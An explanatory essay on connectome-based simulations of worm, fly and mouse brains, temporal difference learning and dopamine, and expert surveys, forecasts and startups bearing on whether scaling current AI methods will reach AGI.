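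The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* describes how Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton stimulated the living worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. In 2023 the group reported that a model based on the connectome, the map of the worm's synapses, could not reproduce the flow of signals. Neurons often responded to others they had no synapses with, probably because of neuropeptides, signalling molecules that drift between cells.

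The group later trained another model on some of these recordings and restricted it to the worm's real connections. It predicted most of the remaining responses, whereas a model with scrambled connections did poorly. The wiring therefore matters, but researchers also need to measure activity to work out what each connection does.

They don't yet have enough of these measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues discuss networks that Quilee Simeon's team trained on recordings from 284 worms. These networks can predict neural activity about 20 steps, or 14 seconds, ahead. Predicting 180 steps ahead, or about two minutes, would take recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms.

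OpenWorm, a project begun in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl, but its developers still list learning as a future goal. BAAIWorm, from 2024, connects a detailed simulation of 136 neurons to a simulated body with 96 muscles, and the body zigzags towards an attractive chemical. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) classes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour rather than a complete digital worm. Living worms learn to approach smells that came with food and to avoid ones that came with harm. BAAIWorm's connection strengths don't change after its designers fit them, so it only reproduces a fixed response.

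### The fly

The fruit fly is a better test, because researchers can switch single types of neuron on and off in living flies and compare the results with a model's predictions. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of 127,400 neurons from the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. All of its neurons follow the same rule. Each adds up incoming signals, which fade within milliseconds, and fires when its voltage has risen by 7 millivolts. The strength of a signal is

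signal = ± number of synapses × 0.275 mV,

with a plus if the sending neuron excites others and a minus if it inhibits them. By the model's equations, about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire. The team took every other setting from earlier work and adjusted only the 0.275.

The researchers then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis to feed. The model had predicted that 11 types would have this effect, and 10 of them did, as did 4 of the other 95. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a model that always predicted no movement would have been right about 92 of the 106 types. The model found 10 of the 14 effective types with one false alarm, which is impressive for a prediction made from wiring alone.

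Shiu's model does not learn. Its neurons are silent until something drives them, and its synapses never change.

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes another 2024 model. The researchers connected its neurons according to the connectome, then trained the network to detect motion in video by adjusting the settings that the connectome doesn't provide. The trained network correctly predicted the responses of many individual neurons in living flies. However, all of its learning took place during this training, and the finished model does not learn from new input.

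The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* points out that most published models have predicted simple functions that researchers already understood. Kyllmann and Keesey report an exception, in which a simulation of the fly's nerve cord predicted that DNb08, a neuron nobody had tested, could start rhythmic leg movements. Experiments confirmed the prediction.

Training can also hide how little the wiring contributes. In 2026 the company Eon Systems announced it had "uploaded" a fly and showed the result walking through a virtual world. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, outside researchers suspected that a random network might have made the virtual fly walk just as well. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the upload wasn't a full copy of a fly.

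In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed that the suspicion was reasonable. They connected the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body and trained a separate network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The body walked realistically, although worms have no legs. All the learning happened in the separate network, and the researchers argue that random wiring could have replaced the worm's.

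Minnick and colleagues avoided this problem by not training any part of their model. They applied Shiu's settings to a model of a fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons, and put the model into a virtual body. The virtual fly reached 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas with obstacles. It reached only 18% after the researchers rewired the model so that each neuron kept the same number of connections but was connected to different neurons.

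However, the brain contributed less to these results than it might seem. A hand-written rule compared the smell on the fly's left and right and calculated the turn. The brain mainly supplied that rule with a single number for how attractive the smell was. In a simpler arena, the fly found no sources after the researchers removed the brain region that produces this number, and found all of them again when they replaced the number with a constant. The measured wiring makes the fly approach a smell, but the experiment doesn't show that the wiring can work out which way to turn.

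### A simulated fly that learns

Flies store memories of smells in a brain region called the mushroom body. Each smell activates a small share of the Kenyon cells there, which connect to output neurons that promote approach or avoidance. If a fly is hurt while it smells something, its dopamine neurons fire. This weakens the connections from the active Kenyon cells to the output neurons that promote approach.

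Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, added this rule to a model of the whole brain:

loss of strength = 5 × 10⁻⁶ × Kenyon cell's firing rate × dopamine neurons' firing rate × original strength.

If a Kenyon cell fires 20 times a second and the dopamine neurons fire 100 times a second, one pairing weakens the connection by 1% of its original strength. Connections from Kenyon cells that are silent at that moment don't weaken. After 30 pairings, the approach neurons' response to the punished smell fell from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes a second, while their response to another smell changed little.

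Asis then punished the second smell without resetting the brain. The model learned this lesson 85.5% as well as an untrained brain did and kept 88% of the first lesson. This is continual learning on a tiny scale, and the wiring helps explain it. Each smell activated fewer than 9% of the Kenyon cells, and the two groups of cells barely overlapped. The two lessons changed mostly different connections, so the second did little damage to the first.

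Keeping memories apart conflicts with a fly's need to treat similar smells alike. Minnick and colleagues added a similar rule to their model and varied how many of five smell channels two odours shared. When the odours shared none, the untrained one showed 13% of the trained one's change. When they shared four, it showed 96%. This overlap lets the fly generalise, but it would also let a new lesson disturb an old one.

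Asis also tested whether the fly could learn and unlearn repeatedly. With the rule above, which only weakens connections, the fly got stuck after one round. It relearned in all four rounds with a second rule, which also strengthens a connection when dopamine arrives before the smell.

Both models took their learning rule from decades of experiments on living flies, not from the connectome, and the researchers delivered the punishment signal themselves. They also had to correct how the models built from the map responded to smells. In Asis's model, different smells at first produced almost the same activity. In Minnick's, the simulated fly learned to avoid an odour even when it was punished without that odour present, until the team cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15%. The amount of forgetting also depends on such choices. When Asis included the weakest connections, which he had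 originally left out, one simulated brain kept 69% of its first memory instead of 89%.

Comparing maps of trained and untrained flies could show more directly what learning changes. Kyllmann and Keesey mention this as a future possibility.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse

The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The MICrONS project published the map in 2025, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that it contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before mapping the tissue, the project recorded the activity of tens of thousands of neurons in the same mouse while it watched films, so researchers could compare wiring with activity. They found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to be connected.

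In a companion study, Eric Wang and colleagues trained an artificial network to predict how neurons in the mouse's visual cortex respond to video. It could also predict responses to kinds of images that were not in its training data, and it could be adapted to a new mouse with little data. But it was trained on recorded neural activity, not on the wiring between neurons. Its weights also stay fixed after training, so it does not learn to recognise a film from repeated viewing, as a mouse does.

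The lack of a complete brain map is a much bigger obstacle to modelling a whole mouse brain than computing power. One chip would be fast enough to run the model, and several could hold the one or two terabytes of data that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate it would need with simple neurons. Images of the whole brain at a resolution of ten nanometres would fill about an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes, and they wouldn't show the rules by which its synapses change.

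### A learning rule that machines had first

Brain science and machine learning have come closest over temporal difference learning, the method that lets Sutton's chess program reward a good capture before the game is over. Sutton set out the general method in 1988. He and Andrew Barto had developed the idea partly from psychologists' experiments on conditioning. The rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α δ, where δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

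V(s) is the reward the learner expects from situation *s* onwards, *r* is the reward it receives, and *s*′ is the next situation. The step size α sets how fast it learns, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. The prediction error, δ, is positive when things turn out better than expected.

Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets juice worth 1, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. The light comes without warning, so the monkey expects nothing just before it.

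| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the juice | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Juice withheld after training | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz found much the same pattern in the dopamine neurons of monkeys. At first the neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. After training, they fired at the signal that preceded the juice and no longer at the juice itself. If the juice failed to come, their firing dropped below its normal rate. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed what became one of the best-known theories in neuroscience, that these neurons broadcast the prediction error.

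Recent experiments have cast doubt on the theory that dopamine signals the difference between expected and actual reward. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Mohan Namboodiri and colleagues gave mice sugar water at random times. As the mice came to expect rewards in that setting, each drop should have surprised them less and released less dopamine, but it released more. The team proposed that animals learn by working backwards from important events to what usually came before them, and that dopamine marks the events worth tracing back. In 2023 Luke Coddington and colleagues reported that dopamine in mice behaved more like a control on the speed of learning than an error signal.

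Dennis Burke and colleagues in Namboodiri's laboratory later found that mice whose rewards came ten times as far apart learned in about a tenth as many trials, so both groups took about the same total time. The usual version of temporal difference learning does not predict this. The number of rewards an animal needs therefore depends on their spacing, which complicates every comparison with machines that counts trials.

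There is also evidence for the theory. If there is a delay between the light and the juice, the error should move back from the juice towards the light during training, and Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues observed such a shift in mice in 2022. Lechen Qian and colleagues later found that a temporal difference model explained results that Jeong's theory could not, provided the model properly represented the waiting time between trials. This condition points to a weakness in the theory, which is that its predictions depend on how the animal divides its experience into situations. Nobody can observe that division, so a defender can often find one that fits the results.

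### Does AI need more neuroscience?

In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Anthony Zador and 26 colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, argued that AI should borrow from brains. They said that neuroscience had driven progress in AI before, and that machines most lack the ability, shared by all animals, to deal with the physical world. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to match a living one. An artificial beaver, for example, might have to build a dam. They also called for more funding and for researchers trained in both neuroscience and AI.

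The neuroscientist Samuel Gershman examined the historical part of this argument in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024). He concluded that AI researchers had taken loose inspiration from brains, but that ideas had mostly passed from AI to neuroscience.

Much of the record supports him. Researchers devised a form of temporal difference learning that predicts a range of possible rewards before Will Dabney and colleagues reported signs of it in the dopamine neurons of mice in 2020. Long-Ji Lin made simulated robots replay their past experience in 1992, two years before a famous study showed that rats' brain cells repeat the day's activity during sleep. The transformer came out of work on machine translation. The convolutional network is the clearest example of borrowing from animal brains. Kunihiko Fukushima modelled its forerunner around 1980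 on findings about the visual cortex of cats.

Gershman's history is weaker evidence about abilities that machines still lack, because engineers may have succeeded first at the abilities that needed no help from biology. Engineers did look to brains for ideas about lifelong learning. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind cited evidence that mouse brains protect the synapses behind a learned skill, and built a network that resists changes to the weights most important for old tasks. It learned a series of Atari games much better than an ordinary network, but not as well as separate networks trained on one game each.

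Engineers can also borrow from a brain without copying all of it. They could try a design based on the fly's separate groups of Kenyon cells. They could also make α grow with the time since the last reward, as Burke's result suggests, so that a machine learns more from rare rewards. This would be a small change to an existing program, but it could also make the machine draw strong conclusions from a single lucky accident, much as Seligman did from one bad dinner.

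## What researchers expect and where they place their bets

Small borrowings like this may be enough, or machines may need a thorough redesign. No experiment has settled the question, so people often turn to expert opinion. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey in which 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

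### What the 76% rejected

The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. More than half were in North America. People who train the largest models were probably a small minority.

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of all 475 respondents doubted that scaling large language models would produce human-level intelligence. The question was broader. Fortune (2025) describes it as covering current approaches in general, which would include world models and robots that learn by trial and error. The 76% may also be a share of a smaller group, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31%, or about 147 people, answered those on AI with a body. People who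 choose to answer questions about AGI may already have firm views on it.

The survey's wording is ambiguous enough that two respondents who expect the same future could give opposite answers. Suppose a developer adds replay and nightly weight updates to a language model, and it begins to learn on the job. One respondent might call this a current approach with a small repair, while another might call it a new approach.

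Other answers suggest what respondents would add. On human-level reasoning, 61.8% said at least half of the technique would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. That estimate now looks too high, because language models have produced new mathematics with neural networks doing most of the reasoning. Symbolic programs sometimes check the proofs. Of those who answered the questions about AI with a body, 80% thought it was helpful to learn from psychology, neuroscience or philosophy. Only 35% thought artificial evolution was a promising route.

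### Newer surveys ask when

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from the same experts and from superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the panel's April and May 2026 survey. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does better than nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

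The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert saw a 50% chance of it by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall chance of 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039.

This definition leaves out most of what animals do. A system could meet it without being able to clear a table. Its weights could even be frozen, if training and notes had prepared it for every office job. The forecast is therefore weak evidence about whether machines will learn as animals do, or by what route.

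Dates like these also depend heavily on wording. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. According to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), the median date was 2047 when researchers were asked about machines doing all tasks, but 2116 when they were asked about automating all occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that optimists may be more likely to take part in such surveys, and that expertise in AI is different from a record of predicting it well.

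*Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a study that Stanford University publishes every five years. The study's twelve panelists credit scaling with the main advances since 2021, but think that new, high-quality data is running short and that compute for the leading models costs too much. They expect smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason to drive the next phase. Giving models more time to reason also uses more compute, so the panel is predicting only a partial move away from scaling. The panel is not fully independent of the AAAI report, because its chair, Michael Wooldridge, also sat on the AAAI panel, and another member, Peter Norvig, contributed to the AAAI chapter on AGI.

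### How earlier forecasts have done

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament that included questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares their answers with what happened. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
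|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Across all the questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple program that continued the existing trend.

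Later forecasts of AI were often too low as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median LEAP expert expected the best model to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though the problems change over time and later sets may be harder. In the spring of 2026, experts also predicted the length of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, and the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

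LEAP's forecast for mathematics also looks cautious. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The forecast allowed for an early success, but few of these experts can have expected one within about a year.

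According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast in its survey for 2025 was about right on test scores and too low on revenue. The median participant expected AI to surpass people at every cognitive task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared participants who expected this by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found that the two groups had predicted 2025 progress about equally well. Short-term accuracy is therefore not evidence of whose long-term view is right.

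These records show that experts have often underestimated the speed of progress in AI. They are much weaker evidence that scaling is enough, because the methods also changed. A forecaster in 2022 could have correctly predicted what larger models would do and still missed the Olympiad result, which came after developers began training models to reason step by step.

Forecasts about the route itself are harder to check. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, recalls Chollet's claim that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, a criticism of the industry's focus on language models. Nobody can observe what would have happened without OpenAI. But if language models had set progress back that far, they should do badly on tests of learning in unfamiliar situations. They did at first, and then an OpenAI model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3,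 a set of games from Chollet's foundation, when the software around the model preserved its reasoning. Chollet can fairly reply that the games don't test general intelligence, but his claim looks less plausible than it did when language models were failing them.

Optimists about computing power have a mixed record too. Moravec predicted that trainable robots would follow once computers matched a mouse's brain, but he was too early by more than a decade. Allen's 2011 forecast was too pessimistic about how soon software could advance without brain science.

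### Forecasts by name

Ilya Sutskever divides recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research. Continued large gains from bigger training runs with an unchanged method would be evidence against his forecast. Pretraining has improved unusually fast since early 2026, but Anthropic credits most of its recent gains to better algorithms, not larger training runs. This fits his forecast fairly well, although companies did not have to abandon the transformer or pretraining to make these gains.

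Yann LeCun told the news agency AFP in February 2025 that "just scaling up" language models would not lead to human-level AI, Fortune reports. A language model that reached human level through size alone would prove him wrong. None has, and perhaps none will, because companies now routinely add reinforcement learning, tools and memory. His forecast could therefore stay true even if human-level AI doesn't require his own alternative.

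LeCun argues that machines need a model of how the world works. Transformer describes two experiments on whether a network can form one just by predicting what comes next. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. Its internal activity came to represent the board, and it used this representation to choose moves. In the other experiment, networks learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but their internal map of the city contained impossible streets. A network can learn a sound model of a small, regular world from sequences alone, but accurate predictions do not guarantee one. This gives some support to LeCun's worry, but not to his remedy.

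Demis Hassabis thinks existing techniques might reach AGI "with some innovation", and gives about even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. No single outcome can refute a forecast of 50%. But a language model that learned on the job for months through a combination of known methods, such as replay and self-distillation, would be strong evidence that lifelong learning, at least, needed no big new idea. Nobody has shown this with a large model.

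Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sounds more confident. Fortune quotes him as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". Because he said only "could", he would not be proved wrong if AGI did not arrive by the end of that year. But the year is almost over, and AI does not yet meet LEAP's definition. For example, no model reliably did acceptable work in Epoch's trial with tasks from its own office. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2025 that systems "that start to point to AGI" were coming into view, which is too vague to test.

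Present methods could also be enough if AI built with them can discover better ones. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories wanted governments to prepare ways to slow AI down and were not chosen as a representative sample, so their number does not measure how common the belief is. They do include senior people such as Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan.

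Adam Marblestone told Transformer that scaling might solve lifelong learning indirectly, if a scaled-up model could work as a researcher and invent a solution. He doubts that this will happen soon, because he thinks language models will have difficulty moving beyond the approach that produced them. A good method for lifelong learning that came mainly from an AI system would be evidence against his view, but nobody seems to have reported one yet.

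### Why 2036 might look ordinary

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (September 2026) asked three researchers to suppose that superintelligent machines had not transformed the world by 2036 and to name the most likely technical reason. Because they were asked to argue against rapid progress, their answers are best read as explanations of what might go wrong.

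Beren Millidge of Zyphra, a company that develops open models, worked on the scaling law for loss of plasticity. He suggested that AI might become extremely good at everything people can turn into a test or a training environment, but never generalise well beyond that. This would also require continual learning to remain unsolved. He called this scenario unlikely because he already sees skills from reinforcement learning carry over to other tasks. The recent gains from practice at the board game Earthborne Rangers are also some evidence against it, unless they came from training on similar games.

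John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to models' uneven ability. He said each new model amazes people, then begins to seem dumb after about a month, once they find its weak spots. A model that writes far more code than a person does not make a researcher a hundred times more productive, because its poor judgement and limited ability to check its own work still slow the research. For example, if a model makes 90% of a project a hundred times faster and leaves the other 10% unchanged, the project takes 0.9/100 + 0.1 = 0.109 of the original time, so it is only about nine times as fast. Schulman's explanation would be wrong if models' weakest research skills improved as quickly as their strongest. Epoch's office tasks suggest that they have not, since the models did worst at designing experiments and interpreting the results.

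Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, thinks the outcome depends on how far a transformer trained with reinforcement learning is from the best learner a chip could run. If the distance is large, an AI slightly better than any human researcher might improve itself more slowly than people usually assume. Even if a company ran hundreds of thousands of copies, they would have to cross that distance before they became much better learners. Nobody can measure the distance today, but large, repeated gains from small changes to the current method would suggest that it doesn't matter much in practice. There were several such gains in 2026.

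None of the three gave a shortage of computing power as the main reason. They were more worried about generalisation, judgement and the learning method. Two of these concerns would also explain why machines don't learn like animals.

### Companies on another route

Several researchers have founded companies to test their doubts about scaling. LeCun's AMI Labs aims to build world models that cover more than the physical world. For example, an office assistant with such a model could break a goal like entering a new market into smaller steps and compare plans before acting. The publication Transformer reports that AMI raised over $1 billion with no plans for revenue. V-JEPA 2, the best-known result behind AMI's approach, came from Meta.

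David Silver raised over $1 billion in April for Ineffable Intelligence, which has no product and intends to train agents by reinforcement learning without any human data. At DeepMind he led the work on AlphaZero, which learned chess without examples of human games and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Silver hopes that this way of learning will carry over to other problems, such as protein folding, where tricks learned at chess would be useless. If training in one world helped an agent learn a very different one much faster than a new agent could, that would be good evidence for his approach. AdA, the DeepMind agent that learned to experiment within minutes, did something similar, but only within its own simulated world.

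Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed's Oak Lab is the company most directly concerned with animal-like learning. Sutton and Javed told Sequoia Capital in an interview that they want to combine a learned step size for every weight with continual backpropagation, an algorithm older than the company. Sutton compares the fresh random units in continual backpropagation to seeds, because ordinary training can improve existing units but does not create new ones.

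Javed illustrates the kind of learning he wants from machines with people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. Their brains replace knowledge that had been correct for decades. A machine that recovered from the permanent loss of a sensor, and kept its other skills, would be a clear sign of progress. Some robots already adapt to jammed motors, but that adjustment is much quicker and narrower.

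Sutton and Javed also want a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Javed concedes that this is impossible today, because just keeping the weights in memory probably takes more power than that. Sutton is counting on better hardware. If efficiency doubles every 18 months, it grows about a hundredfold in ten years (2^(10/1.5) ≈ 100). A machine that needs 2,000 watts today would then need 20 watts in 2036. The goal therefore depends on both a new learning method and a decade of better chips.

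Most of this work is at an early stage, as two smaller companies show. Odyssey raised $310 million to build world models, which its head, Oliver Cameron, compares to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Unreasonable Labs, which combines language models with explicit concepts, raised $13.5 million. It reported that in an early demonstration its system suggested a layered structure like a butterfly's wing for a sheet that had to be strong, light and flexible. Transformer's writer and editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got a similar answer, so the demonstration doesn't show that adding explicit concepts helped.

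### What the money shows

Large investments in these companies are weak evidence that their methods will work. An investor who puts in $1 million and would get back $100 million from a success breaks even on average if the chance of success is only 1%, so investors can sensibly fund a company they are almost sure will fail. Investors also follow reputations and fashions. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding."

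Investment favours scaling, but it isn't good evidence of which route will work. Fortune wrote in 2025 that hundreds of billions of dollars were going into computing hardware, roughly a hundred times what the new companies pursuing other routes have raised. However, much of that hardware serves paying customers, and a new learning method would probably need it too. The AI100 panel found that AI "is not yet paying its way", so even the largest of these investments may not earn a return.

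How companies divide their research may be slightly more informative, because they know more about their own unpublished results than investors do. OpenAI, which has benefited more than almost anyone from scaling transformers, recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new designs. OpenAI evidently thinks a better design is possible, but it can explore one without expecting the transformer to fail, and one hire is little evidence of how likely it thinks a replacement is.
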